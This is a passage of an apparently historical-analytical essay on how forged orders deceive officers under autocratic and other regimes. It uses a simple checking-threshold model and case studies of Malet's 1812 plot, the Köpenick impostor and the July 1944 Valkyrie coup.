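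Secrecy can also make genuine orders hard to verify. When a ruler gives his armies and agencies separate orders, the person an officer calls to check an order may not know about it. Quinlivan notes that Iraq's chief of staff in 1990 later reported that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge. An officer who called him that night to verify the order to cross the border might well have heard that no such order existed.

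Something similar happened in South Vietnam in March 1975. President Nguyen Van Thieu, who had pledged never to give up territory, suddenly ordered a general to abandon most of the Central Highlands. The general's officers didn't believe him when he passed the order on. The general staff in Saigon didn't know about the order at first, so an officer who called them to check it would have had reason to think it was forged, even though it was genuine.

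Officers who learn that such calls often give the wrong answer will probably stop relying on them. They may then wait for the ruler's personal word before doing anything, which makes the whole army depend on one man. Or they may obey whichever order sounds most urgent, which helps a forger.

### Loyal officers and a false ruler

That dependence was extreme in Iraq. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated the country's weapons programmes, the Republican Guard, several militias and all four intelligence agencies reported directly to Saddam. These separate reporting lines made it hard for any one agency to deceive him, but they also meant that nobody else could confirm his orders with the same authority if he was out of reach. The American commander Tommy Franks said during the invasion that for days he had seen no credible evidence that anyone was controlling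 the regime from the top.

A ruler's own habits can make confirmation harder. Hafez al-Asad mostly gave instructions by calling his subordinates himself, so a good imitator would have been using the normal channel for his orders. By one account, only three or four security chiefs were allowed to call him, so most other officers who heard his voice on the phone had no direct way to call back. They would have had to go through one of those chiefs and admit that they doubted the president.

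Most coup-proofing is also designed to detect disloyalty. Informers listen for complaints and secret meetings, and political officers watch for commanders who act against the regime. An officer who obeys a forged order because he thinks it comes from the president shows none of these signs, and the informer beside him may also believe he is being loyal. Only a check on the order itself, such as a code or a call to the palace, can catch the forgery.

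Coup-proofing can even help an impostor. Talmadge notes that rulers who fear coups often move officers between commands to keep them from forming close bonds with their troops. These moves also make officers less likely to know each other's voices. In October 1963, Ngo Dinh Diem, the president of South Vietnam, suspected Colonel Nguyen Huu Co of plotting against him. Diem gave command of a division near Saigon to a loyal officer, Lam Van Phat, to keep it out of Co's hands. The plotters got a counter-order from a general on their side, and Co flew to the division's headquarters and took it over on the morning of the coup. He then telephoned the loyal general responsible for the region, pretended to be Phat, and told him the change of command had gone smoothly.

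This was a false report rather than a forged order, but it depended on the same kind of impersonation. Co was afraid the general would notice his fake southern accent, but the general didn't. The regime's secrecy then prolonged the deception. Diem's brother had told the general to expect a staged coup meant to expose traitors, so when the general heard of fighting in Saigon, he assumed it was part of the plan. He didn't discover until late that night that the coup was real, and by then Co had moved the ferries the general needed to the far side of the Mekong.

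## Where the two claims part

An officer who doubts an order can obey it or check it first. If checking took no effort and always caught forgeries, he would only have to compare the punishment for asking with the punishment for being fooled. Real checks take effort and sometimes miss a forgery, and including both facts in the comparison makes it clearer what the two views disagree about.

### One officer's choice

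The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It has five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the order is a forgery
- *k*, the effort of checking
- *q*, the penalty for questioning a genuine order
- *F*, the penalty for acting on a forgery
- *d*, the chance that a check exposes a forgery

If the officer obeys straight away, he pays *F* only when the order is a forgery, so obeying costs him *pF* on average. If he checks, he spends *k* whatever happens. He also pays *q* if the order turns out to be genuine, which has probability 1 − *p*. If it is a forgery, the check misses it with probability 1 − *d*, and he then obeys and pays *F* after all. Checking therefore costs *k* + (1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *d*)*F*, and it is the cheaper choice when

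*pF* > *k* + (1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *d*)*F*.

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves *pdF* > *k* + *q* − *pq*. Collecting the terms in *p* then gives a threshold:

*p*\* = (*k* + *q*) / (*q* + *dF*).

The officer should check if he thinks the chance of forgery is above *p*\*, and obey if it is below. A low threshold means that a slight suspicion is enough to make him pick up the phone. With *k* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, three imaginary services come out like this:

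| Service | *q* | *F* | Threshold *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 1 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Hard on questions | 20 | 100 | 0.19 |
| Afraid of a coup | 20 | 1000 | 0.02 |

Suppose an order arrives that looks about 15% likely to be a forgery. An officer in the relaxed service checks it. An officer in the service that is hard on questions obeys it, as the first view predicts. In the service that is afraid of a coup, superiors punish questions just as severely, but an officer still checks the order because being fooled would be much worse for him.

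Harsh regimes can therefore produce more or less checking than mild ones, depending on which mistake they punish harder. Raising all penalties equally doesn't discourage checking in this model. If the relaxed service made both its penalties ten times heavier, its threshold for checking would fall from 11% to about 6%, because the trouble of making a call would matter less compared with the penalties. So the two views could each be right about different countries, or about the same country before and after a coup attempt.

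A standing rule that requires the call changes the result more easily than terror does. A compulsory call gives no offence, so *q* drops to about zero, and in the service that is hard on questions the threshold falls from 19% to about 1%. If the ruler also punishes officers who skip the call even when the order was genuine, and this punishment outweighs the effort of calling, the officer should call however sure he is. The check then no longer depends on his suspicions, which a good forgery doesn't arouse.

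### What sets the penalties

Even a loyal officer may have reason to fear asking whether an order is real. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) models a dictator who has poor information about who his enemies are and knowingly kills and imprisons people who are not enemies. The paper tests this model against the records of Stalin's three major repressions. An officer under such a ruler can't rely on his innocence to protect him, whether he questions an order or obeys a forged one. Poor information may therefore raise both *q* and *F*, and it encourages silence only if it raises *q* by a larger proportion than *F*.

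The officer also has to guess what the penalties are. In the model of *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), people have only rough estimates of how much dissent the authorities tolerate, how severely they punish anything beyond that, and how closely they watch. Someone who wants to object more than the authorities tolerate does best either to object right up to that limit or to object as much as he likes and accept the punishment. An officer with doubts can do something similar by asking headquarters, for example, how many trucks to bring, an ordinary question that may still reveal that nobody there has heard of the operation. Such disguised checks have a low *q*, but probably also a lower *d* than a plain question.

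Evidence from an ordinary company suggests that people are more likely to report their suspicions when superiors welcome such reports. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month experiment in which a large firm sent its staff simulated phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords or install harmful software. Employees could report suspicious emails with a button, and they kept using it at a steady rate throughout. Those who received confirmation that they had reported a bad email were more likely to report others. No one at the firm risked severe punishment, so the experiment provides evidence about a low *q* but not about a very high one.

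### Checks that fail

The probability *d* that a check exposes a forgery deserves as much attention as the penalties but gets less in the rival views. If checks in the service that punishes questions harshly expose only 30% of forgeries instead of 90%, the threshold rises from 19% to 42%. Forgers benefit because officers check less often and their checks catch fewer forgeries.

An autocracy could have a low *d* for reasons unrelated to how it treats people who question orders. One is secrecy, which can leave the person who answers the phone unable to tell which orders are real. Another may be incompetence. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* proposes a theory in which repression raises what a dictator stands to lose, so he cares more about his subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence. The theory is about bad policy decisions, but loyal but incompetent duty officers would presumably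 be poor at spotting forgeries too. However, a ruler who fears forged orders can spend money on codes and separate telephone lines, which raise *d* no matter who answers the phone.

The formula also assumes that a check never makes a genuine order look forged, which is wrong in a secretive regime. An officer who expects some genuine orders to fail the check, and expects to be punished for the delay, has another reason not to check.

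### Refusing

Officers can also ignore the order or refuse it. An officer who refuses risks nothing if the order is forged, but may be severely punished if it is genuine. If a service shoots officers for refusing but only reprimands them for calling to check, more will call than refuse. Where an officer can claim that the telegram never arrived or that his trucks have broken down, refusing is less risky, and he may prefer it to a call that puts his doubts on record.

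Refusal can also replace checking entirely. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses a similar choice for an AI agent deciding whether to act on a stored memory that may be false. The agent can act, abstain and take a fixed penalty, or take a penalty to run an imperfect check. Checking is worthwhile only when the harm from acting wrongly would be neither very small nor enormous. If the harm would be very small, the agent should act without checking, because even a bad result wouldn't make abstaining worthwhile. If it would be enormous, the agent should abstain without checking, because even a good result wouldn't make acting safe enough.

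Suppose the agent thinks a memory is as likely to be false as true, and its check is right 80% of the time. A good result then lowers the chance that the memory is false to 20%, and a bad one raises it to 80%. Checking can be worthwhile only in that middle range, where acting wrongly is between 1.25 and 5 times as bad as abstaining. The time and effort of checking narrow the range further.

An officer told by telephone to fire on a crowd may be above that range. Calling back on the same bad line wouldn't settle his doubts, so he refuses. This helps explain why the legality test can stop a forgery that a call-back would miss. Counting how often officers call headquarters also understates how hard they are to fool, because some who don't call have refused.

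### One centre or many recipients

The two views also disagree about who should do the checking, a distrustful ruler's central office or each unit for itself.

Suppose a forger needs ten units to obey, and each independently has an even chance of believing him. He fools all ten about once in a thousand tries (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1024). If one centre decides for all of them and he fools it 5% of the time, he succeeds once in twenty tries, about fifty times as often, even though the centre is only a tenth as likely to be fooled as any single unit. With just five independent units, he would fool them all about 3% of the time, still less often than he fools the centre.

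This result depends on what the forger needs. If he needs only one unit, for instance to seize a ministry or release a prisoner, the careful centre is far safer than ten independent units, because at least one of the ten will believe him in 1,023 tries out of 1,024. In the phishing experiment, about 32% of the 14,733 participants clicked on at least one dangerous link or attachment, so an attacker who needed only one of them would soon have succeeded.

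But some of the same recipients will also report the email. About 10% of employees' reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30 to 40% within half an hour. *Phishing in Organizations* estimates that if an attacker targeted 100 people in a firm of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report the email, one of them very probably within five minutes. The firm could then warn everyone else. An army could do the same with a forged order if its officers may telephone each other, but it loses this advantage if it forbids contact between units.

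### When ten judgements are really one

The figure of one in a thousand assumes that the units' mistakes are unrelated, and they rarely are. Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. In a handbook on nuclear plant safety, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes a simple approach called the Beta Factor Model. It splits each component's chance of failing into a part specific to that component and a part from a shared cause, and assumes that the shared cause makes every component fail at once.

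If each of the ten units has a 50% chance of being fooled, and a tenth of that chance comes from a shared cause, such as a stolen code that they all trust, then the forger fools all ten 5% of the time through that cause alone. The units' separate mistakes add almost nothing to this, so he succeeds about as often as he does against the single centre, even though nine-tenths of each unit's chance of being fooled comes from causes the others don't share.

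Units can be influenced by the same cause without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to treat votes as statistically independent because no voter influences another. Voters who have heard the same lying witness will tend to be wrong together. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List suggest that jurors in every courtroom arguably share the same evidence. Ten colonels who each receive a copy of the same forged telegram are in the same position, and if the letterhead is perfect, none of them can detect the forgery from it.

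Officers also watch each other. The political scientist Naunihal Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each officer wants to do what he expects the others to do. According to *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Good Authority's review of his book, this is one reason plotters seize the main radio station. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, Singh explains that plotters usually announce that they are in control before they are, hoping that unit commanders will believe it and make it true. An officer in that position may obey an order he suspects is forged because he thinks the other units have already obeyed.

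Fear of ending up on the losing side makes this worse. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models coups in which the winners purge the losers, and finds that undecided officers hurry to join rather than wait to see who wins. Past a certain point the effect reverses, because a group that is feared enough is not worth joining. Harsh punishment might therefore link the ten units' decisions even if it made each officer more careful on his own.

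Expectations can also spread refusal. In the model of *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, a ruler's agents disobey an order to repress when they believe others will. But some officers don't wait to see what others do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that one of the coup attempts Singh cites collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination.

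Each recipient may also check less when there are others. Lukyanov and Safaryan show in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) that a person who expects to hear what others discover has less reason to investigate. Each of the ten colonels may assume that another has already called headquarters. Scott Sagan made a similar point in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. He warned that extra guards can backfire because they may all fail for the same reason, they may leave the work to each other, and the people in charge may feel safe enough to take new risks.

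In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the shared failure. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding some could still help substantially. Bunn's point seems right for forged orders too. Ten recipients are a better safeguard than one if they have different information and different superiors, but perhaps not much better if they have the same telegram and the same fears.

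### People who don't calculate

The model describes which way incentives push a duty officer, but officers don't calculate thresholds in the middle of the night, and habit or panic may push harder. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025), in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, had 42 university students make decisions with objectively right answers, both under stress and in calmer conditions. According to Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?*, the researchers' own account, stress did little or no harm unless the students were also under time pressure. The stress was like that before a job interview, much milder than in a coup, but the result suggests that a deadline may help a forger more than a frightening name does.

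The officer also doesn't know *p*. He may never have seen a forged order, and people are bad at noticing things they rarely see. His guess also depends on what others have told him. In the phishing experiment, the group that saw no warning on suspicious emails clicked 3,964 times, while a group that saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times. A regime that constantly talks about traitors may make its officers more wary in a similar way, at least until they start ignoring the warnings.

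The true value of *p* shifts as well, because forgers go where they expect to succeed. If every officer checks, few people will bother to forge orders, and checking will start to look like a waste of time. Headquarters may also take less care over its codes and signatures if it knows every officer will call. Lukyanov and Safaryan find a similar effect. When checking becomes easier, the party supplying the information sometimes supplies less of it, and in some conditions the audience checks more and still ends up worse informed.

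### What the evidence has to settle

Since the model allows either answer, the dispute turns on what officers and rulers actually do. There are five points to look for in the evidence:

- Do obedient officers check? If they obeyed because they never had any doubts, the forgery was simply good, and fear of asking explains nothing.
- Does reaching the ruler end a deception? Central verification works only if someone can get through to the centre in time and believes the answer.
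- Does distrust yield better safeguards? A frightened ruler might raise *d* with codes and locks, or he might only raise the penalties and leave his officers to guess.
- Does fear help impostors? An officer may not dare to question a man who claims to come from the secret police. He may also be so afraid of being fooled that he reports the man at once.
- Do people under the rule of law check more? They can usually ask without being punished, which should help. But they also meet few forged orders and seldom suffer much for believing one, so they may not take the trouble.

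## Does a habit of obedience stop officers from checking? Paris in 1812 and Köpenick in 1906

If forged orders work because officers are afraid to ask about them, some officers should have doubted an order and obeyed it anyway. General Claude-François de Malet's attempt to overthrow Napoleon on 23 October 1812 is a good place to look for them, because many officers and officials met the same forgery in one morning. Two accounts supply most of the detail. Hamel's *Histoire des deux conspirations du général Malet* draws on papers in the French national archives, including drafts in Malet's own hand, but Hamel was an ardent republican who wanted to show that Napoleon's empire was hollow. Savary, who wrote *Mémoires du duc de Rovigo, pour servir à l'histoire de l'empereur Napoléon*, was Napoleon's police minister. The plotters arrested him in his own house, and he had a reputation to rescue.

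### The forged decree

The police had detained Malet, a republican, since an earlier plot in 1808, most recently in a private clinic on the eastern edge of Paris. Napoleon was in Russia, and according to Hamel, no news from him had reached Paris for about two weeks. Malet forged a Senate decree dated 22 October. In it, the senators, informed that Napoleon had died outside Moscow on 7 October, abolished the empire and appointed a provisional government of fifteen. They also gave Malet command of the Paris garrison in place of General Hulin.

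Several clauses in the forgery gave people a reason to go along without checking it. Any official who hindered the new government would become an outlaw and forfeit his property. Malet could reward helpers from a fund of four million francs, and conscripts serving in the National Guard could go home. However, neither Hamel nor Savary mentions an officer who gave the penalty as his reason for obeying.

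Hamel thought anyone could have taken the forged decree for a real one, while the publisher's summary of Lentz (2012), *La conspiration du général Malet*, calls the forgeries crude. Both could be right. Malet had signed the senators' names himself, but few of the people he showed the papers to could have compared them with real signatures, and the story that Napoleon had died in Russia was believable.

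### Colonel Soulier

Malet set out in heavy rain with André Boutreux, a law student wearing a tricolour sash to pass as a police commissioner, and Jean-Auguste Rateau, a corporal in an aide-de-camp's uniform. LeMay, in *The Conspiracy of General Malet, 1812*, says they left at half past two in the morning, while Hamel says they left an hour later. They went to the barracks of the 10th Cohort, a National Guard unit of more than a thousand men. Dague (1996), in *Henri Clarke, Minister of War, and the Malet Conspiracy*, describes the unit's men as having minor disabilities such as flat feet.

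The cohort's commander, Colonel Gabriel Soulier, was ill in bed. Malet introduced himself as General Lamotte, a real officer, and had Boutreux read out a letter from "General Malet". In it, Malet promoted Soulier to general and told him to get his men under arms quietly, without alerting the officers who lodged elsewhere. Savary writes that Soulier burst into tears at the news of Napoleon's death. In Hamel's version, he was so shaken that he changed his shirt three or four times without noticing.

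Soulier checked nothing, though he had time to send a rider across the city to garrison headquarters on the Place Vendôme. He gave his orders soon after four, and the cohort didn't march until about six. He seems to have believed what he heard. There is no sign that he considered checking, or weighed the risk that, if the order was genuine, doing so might annoy his new commander or, at worst, be treated as obstruction.

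Checking the order with Soulier would not have helped his adjutant, Captain Piquerel, because Soulier would have confirmed it. Hamel remarks that a colonel who acted in good faith was more useful to Malet than an accomplice. Boutreux read the decree to the men by lantern light, and they then marched off without cartridges, their muskets still fitted with the wooden flints they used for drill.

### The police minister's letter

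At the prison of La Force, Malet ordered the release of two generals, Victor Lahorie and Maximilien-Joseph Guidal. Both had grievances against Napoleon, and both apparently believed he was dead. The gaoler obeyed Malet, who had a column of troops behind him. Passers-by had no reason to be alarmed by the troops, because it was a Friday, the day the garrison paraded.

Lahorie and Guidal targeted the police. According to Savary, the minister of police, the prefect of police, Étienne-Denis Pasquier, sent a man to warn him as the soldiers arrived. The man insisted on seeing Savary but didn't say why, and Savary had ordered that nobody wake him except in an emergency. A little later, the soldiers broke down Savary's doors. The guards posted at the entrance to the house asked no questions.

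When Lahorie told him that the emperor was dead, Savary answered that he had a letter Napoleon had written that very day, and offered to show it. Lahorie said that this was impossible and didn't look. Savary then told the captain in command of the soldiers, probably Piquerel, that Lahorie was an escaped prisoner and that the captain might face a firing squad within a quarter of an hour. The captain hesitated, and Savary reached for his sword. The captain pushed Savary's hand away and told him that he would go where the captain had orders to take him.

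This captain is the closest example from that morning to a case that would prove the first claim. He had been given a reason to doubt, and he could have read the letter in a minute. But Savary is our only source for the scene, and he blamed the captain's weak character, not a fear of asking questions. The captain also had a fair reason to discount what he heard, because his own colonel had vouched for the news and a minister under arrest would naturally deny it.

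### Colonel Rabbe and Prefect Frochot

Colonel Jean-François Rabbe, who commanded a regiment of the Paris Guard, had shown his loyalty to Napoleon as one of the judges who condemned the duc d'Enghien, a Bourbon prince, to death. At about half past seven an adjutant brought him Malet's papers. Rabbe cried out that they were all lost and sent his companies to the posts on Malet's list. Laborde, an officer on the garrison staff, later demanded to know how he could have done so without an order from headquarters. Rabbe could easily have checked. Malet's orders summoned him to the Place Vendôme anyway, so he could have gone there first and moved his troops afterwards.

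Nicolas Frochot, prefect of the Seine and the senior civil official in Paris, was riding in from his country house when a messenger met him with a note that ended with the Latin words *fuit imperator*, meaning the emperor was no more. At the town hall, Soulier gave him the decree, which named Frochot as a member of the new government. Frochot had a room prepared for its first meeting.

Savary adds that Frochot also called for his carriage to go and see Cambacérès, the arch-chancellor and the most senior figure in the government while Napoleon was away. If so, Frochot was about to check the news with a higher authority when the plot collapsed. In Hamel's version, he left for the arch-chancellor's only after learning that the news was false. Savary's kinder version needs some caution, because he was fond of Frochot and pleaded for him with Napoleon. In both versions, Frochot gave his orders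 before he had checked anything.

Frochot could have checked whether the decree was legal without leaving the room. Under the constitution, Napoleon's crown would pass to his infant son, the King of Rome, so the emperor's death would have given the Senate no grounds for abolishing the empire. The Council of State later reproached Frochot for forgetting this. But Napoleon had taken power in the coup of 18 Brumaire in 1799, which had some appearance of legality. Savary thought that Lahorie, who had been present at that coup, took Malet's plot for something similar. After Brumaire, an unconstitutional decree was only weak evidence of a forgery, as one would expect if the case against autocracies is right.

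### The men who asked questions

General Hulin, the garrison commander, was still in bed when Malet arrived and said he was taking over Hulin's command and arresting him. Hulin asked to see Malet's orders, and Malet shot him in the face. Hulin survived with a bullet in his jaw. A captain of the 10th Cohort who had come upstairs with Malet kept obeying him after the shooting.

Across the street, at garrison headquarters, Colonel Doucet had already received a letter from Malet. It promoted him to general, came with a draft for 100,000 francs, and ordered him to arrest Laborde. Doucet didn't arrest him. In Savary's account, Doucet read the papers several times, then questioned the young officer who had brought them and learned that Malet had freed two prisoners from La Force. He also sent for Laborde, and they read the papers together. All of this took a few minutes. Savary, who thought little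 of Doucet, complains that he dithered when he should have gone to help Hulin.

The sources disagree about what gave Malet away when he walked in:

- Dague writes that Doucet recognised him as an old conspirator from an asylum. Doucet also knew that Napoleon had written to Paris since 7 October and that the Senate hadn't met on the 22nd.
- The history blog Executed Today mentions only the dates of Napoleon's letters.
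- Hamel has Laborde telling Malet that he didn't know him, but knew he was under surveillance.
- Savary gives the credit to one of his own police inspectors, who happened to call at headquarters and told Malet that he had no permission to leave his clinic.

Savary wasn't in the room, but he supervised the questioning that followed, and Hamel used the official files. Their accounts disagree about who spoke, but in both, someone identifies Malet as a detainee just before the officers overpower him. Neither mentions Napoleon's letters at that moment. Dague's account of the letters and the Senate would help explain why Doucet hadn't already obeyed. Most likely the papers made the staff suspicious, and they acted because they recognised Malet.

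This partly supports the second view, that suspicious regimes are hard to fool. Laborde and the inspector knew about Malet because the police kept watch on the regime's enemies. But only a few people had that knowledge, and it reached headquarters partly by luck. The other officers Malet dealt with that morning could not use it.

By nine o'clock the plot was over. Doucet and Laborde showed the soldiers on the square their bound and gagged prisoner and told them the emperor was alive. Most of the men went back to barracks as readily as they had left them, so obedience also helped end the deception quickly. Soulier took longer to persuade and kept showing Laborde his written orders. At the police prefecture, a lieutenant who had welcomed the news of Napoleon's death tried to arrest Pasquier a second time.

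### The price of good faith

A military court condemned fourteen men to death, according to both Savary and Executed Today. Dague says 23 were convicted and all but two of them shot, but Savary was a minister at the time and is probably right. Soulier was among those who died. Rabbe and Corporal Rateau were spared, and Hamel believes a well-placed relative saved Rateau.

Savary was convinced that the officers had acted in good faith, and recalled that they were inconsolable that anyone might think they had acted knowingly. He believed that Napoleon would have spared everyone except Malet, Lahorie and Guidal if he had been in Paris. Frochot lost his post, Napoleon disbanded the Paris Guard, and the war minister, Henri Clarke, sent the 10th Cohort to Bremen. Napoleon made Doucet a general, a rank Malet had already given him.

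A heavy penalty for being fooled makes an officer more likely to check an order, but only if he considers that it might be false. Soulier and Rabbe don't seem to have considered this, so even the threat of a firing squad might not have made them careful. A standing rule that troops could not leave barracks until headquarters had confirmed the order would probably have worked better.

Napoleon was more troubled that nobody had thought of his heir. On the journey home from Russia he complained that Clarke paraded his devotion but hadn't pulled on his boots and run to the barracks to swear loyalty to the King of Rome. He had some reason to worry, because an army loyal to one man is easier to fool with false news of his death. Soulier wept for Napoleon and Rabbe despaired, yet both accepted within minutes that his dynasty was finished.

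Napoleon also told Savary to plan a new gendarmerie for Paris, placed between the civil and military authorities so that neither could misuse it. Suspicious rulers favour this kind of coup-proofing, but Napoleon added it only after a forger had shown that it was missing. Until then, he had a large secret police but had left Paris vulnerable to anyone who could deceive a colonel.

### Absence, ambition and disloyalty

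Napoleon's absence is another possible explanation for what happened in Paris. He was too far away to deny his own death. Clarke's report on the plot took about two weeks to reach him by special courier, whereas officers in Berlin in 1944 could telephone their ruler's headquarters. Only people who had seen a recent letter from Napoleon could directly disprove Malet's main lie. But the Senate, the arch-chancellor and the war minister were all in Paris, and any of them could have told an officer that the Senate had not met the night before. Napoleon's absence therefore explains Malet's timing better than Soulier and Rabbe's failure to send anyone to ask.

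Malet's offers may have helped too. Soulier, Rabbe and Doucet all stood to become generals, and the ordinary soldiers were to receive extra pay. But Doucet arrested Malet despite an offer much like Soulier's, and Soulier's grief makes it hard to believe that he was thinking mainly of his career.

Whittaker (2007), in *Political conspiracy in Napoleonic France*, puts more weight on divided loyalties. Napoleon had staffed his government with republicans and monarchists as well as his own supporters, and Whittaker argues that the officers' readiness to obey without question showed how fragile the regime was. This explanation fits Lahorie and Guidal well, and perhaps Frochot, who Hamel suspects briefly hoped that liberty was returning. It also fits the conscripts, who had good reason to want to go home, and may explain why few soldiers objected. But it doesn't fit Soulier and Rabbe, the colonels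 Malet deceived into supplying most of his troops, who seem to have been devoted to Napoleon.

### The Captain of Köpenick

On 16 October 1906, almost a century later, a 57-year-old shoemaker named Wilhelm Voigt posed as an army captain, then took over and robbed the town hall of Köpenick, near Berlin. His case had none of the complications of the Paris one. The Kaiser was alive, and Voigt promised nobody a promotion and had no political cause. Imperial Germany had courts and written law, but also a strong military culture in which people greatly respected an officer's uniform. The case therefore helps to separate the effects of a habit of obedience from those of autocratic rule.

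Voigt had received prison sentences totalling 25 years, and the police had recently ordered him out of Berlin because of his record. He bought parts of a used Prussian Guards uniform from several shops. He stopped four grenadiers and their sergeant near a barracks and told them to come with him. He sent the sergeant to report to his superiors, collected six more soldiers from a shooting range, and took the ten soldiers to Köpenick by train.

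There is no record that any of the soldiers asked Voigt who he was or who had sent him. They could have asked for a written order or the name of his regiment, but a private who demanded proof from a Guards captain could expect trouble. They also had little reason to be suspicious, since captains gave soldiers orders every day and a train journey was an ordinary thing to order. The sergeant could more easily have checked with his superiors, who might have known that no captain had authority to borrow his men, but Voigt had sent him away.

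At the town hall, Voigt posted the soldiers at the exits and arrested the mayor, Georg Langerhans, and the treasurer, von Wiltberg, for corruption. When the mayor asked to see a warrant, Voigt pointed to his soldiers' bayonets and said they were his authority. The English writer G. K. Chesterton found this the most absurd part of the affair, because no real soldier would talk like that. The mayor may have thought so too, but the ten armed soldiers in his town hall took Voigt for a real officer.

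He couldn't easily have called Berlin either, because Voigt had told the local police to block calls there from the post office for an hour. Voigt took 4,002 marks and 37 pfennigs from the treasury and signed a receipt with the name of his former prison warden. A receipt protects a treasurer if someone later asks where the money went, but it doesn't show that the man taking the money has any right to it. Voigt sent his prisoners to a guardhouse in Berlin under escort and told the remaining soldiers to stay at their posts for half an hour. Then he changed his clothes at the station and disappeared.

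The police caught Voigt ten days later, after a former cellmate informed on him, and a court sentenced him to four years. The Kaiser, who was reportedly amused, pardoned him in August 1908. Most Germans found the robbery clever and very funny, and Voigt toured as a celebrity. British newspapers, which had complained about German militarism for years, treated the robbery as proof of it, and the *Illustrated London News* mocked the Germans for worshipping a uniform. But one robbery can't show that German soldiers were easier to fool than British ones.

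Köpenick shows that soldiers don't need to live under a dictator to follow an impostor. Along with the march of the 10th Cohort, it supports a weaker form of the first claim, in which habit matters more than fear. The soldiers in both cities obeyed quickly because nothing about the order made them doubt it, and their obedience then made the impostor dangerous to people who did have doubts.

Hulin and Langerhans dared to ask, but they made the mistake of asking the impostor, who in each case answered with a weapon. Doucet got further by questioning the officer who had brought the letter instead. Rank gave all three the confidence to ask, but it wasn't enough by itself, since Rabbe and Frochot were also senior and asked nobody. The people who could contradict Malet that morning knew something he couldn't control, such as the date of a letter from Russia or the name of a patient in a clinic.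 A private in the 10th Cohort knew neither, so he would have had little to check the order against even in an army that encouraged him to question it.

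## Does a call to the top end the deception? Berlin in 1944, Madrid in 1981 and Ankara in 2016

On 20 July 1944, German officers who had just tried to kill Adolf Hitler told the army he was dead, the same lie Malet had told about Napoleon. But Hitler had survived and, unlike Napoleon, could be reached by telephone.

### The Valkyrie plan

The officers used an existing army emergency plan, codenamed Valkyrie. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) traces it to the winter of 1941–42, when the army needed a way to mobilise reinforcements quickly. The troops came from the Reserve Army, which trained recruits and commanded the units stationed inside Germany. General Friedrich Olbricht, who ran one of its main offices in Berlin, extended the plan to cover unrest at home, such as a revolt by prisoners of war. From the summer of 1943 Colonel Henning von Tresckow, and after him Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg,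 rewrote it as the outline of a coup. Every Friday the commanders of Germany's military districts (seventeen by 1944) told Olbricht's staff how many Valkyrie troops they had ready, so an order to start the plan would surprise nobody.

Few of the people who were to carry out the 1944 coup in Berlin knew its purpose. Heinemann (2020) explains in *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs* that even staff in the plotters' own building, the Bendlerblock, were to think they were putting down a coup by part of the Nazi apparatus. The English text of the first teleprinter message, in *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group* (Stauffenberg, 1944), begins "The Führer Adolf Hitler is dead!" and blames "an unscrupulous clique of party leaders" for trying to seize power. It then announces that the government has declared martial law and given Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben command of the armed forces.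 A second message ordered the military districts to arrest regional party leaders, ministers and police chiefs, and to occupy the concentration camps. A loyal Nazi officer could have carried out these orders believing he was defending Hitler's state.

The orders were partly forged and partly sent through a hijacked channel. Witzleben was a real field marshal and a willing plotter, but he had no command at the time. His message was a forgery because it claimed the authority of a government that knew nothing about it. The second message, which Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte (1960) reproduces with a sending time of 6 p.m., was sent in the name of General Friedrich Fromm, the commander of the Reserve Army, whom the plotters had already locked up. But the teleprinters belonged to the Reserve Army, and Stauffenberg was Fromm's chief of staff. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, conceded in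 a broadcast that the plotters had had access to official channels for a time, according to a press report of July 1944, Papers Past's *Goebbels's Account*.

A district commander who called the Bendlerblock to check an order would therefore have reached the plotters, who had expected such calls. Hoffmann (1984), in *Warum misslang das Attentat vom 20. Juli 1944?*, argues that the coup needed someone who could answer the calls credibly and explain why the chain of command had suddenly changed. Only Stauffenberg had anything like Fromm's authority, so after setting off a bomb in East Prussia he had to travel 500 kilometres back to Berlin to run the coup.

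### Two early telephone calls

The bomb went off at the Wolf's Lair, Hitler's headquarters, at about a quarter to one. When Stauffenberg tried to leave, a sergeant named Kolbe stopped him at the outer gate because an alarm had closed the area, and they called the commandant's office. The commandant was at the scene of the explosion, and his adjutant didn't know why the alarm had sounded. The adjutant accepted Stauffenberg's word that he had permission to leave and confirmed this to Kolbe. The SS report reprinted in Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte excuses the adjutant because alarms were common and Stauffenberg was a decorated, badly wounded officer with valid papers. Kolbe was right to check, but the adjutant knew less about the explosion than Stauffenberg did.

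In Berlin, the other plotters delayed acting in the early afternoon. Erich Fellgiebel, the signals chief and a fellow plotter at headquarters, had sent word that something terrible had happened and that Hitler was alive. Five days earlier, the plotters had alerted troops before an attempt that Stauffenberg then couldn't carry out, and they had barely managed to pass the alert off as an exercise. They didn't want to risk that again until they knew Hitler was dead. Heinemann writes that the first preparatory orders went out from about two o'clock, while the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944* puts the start at around four.

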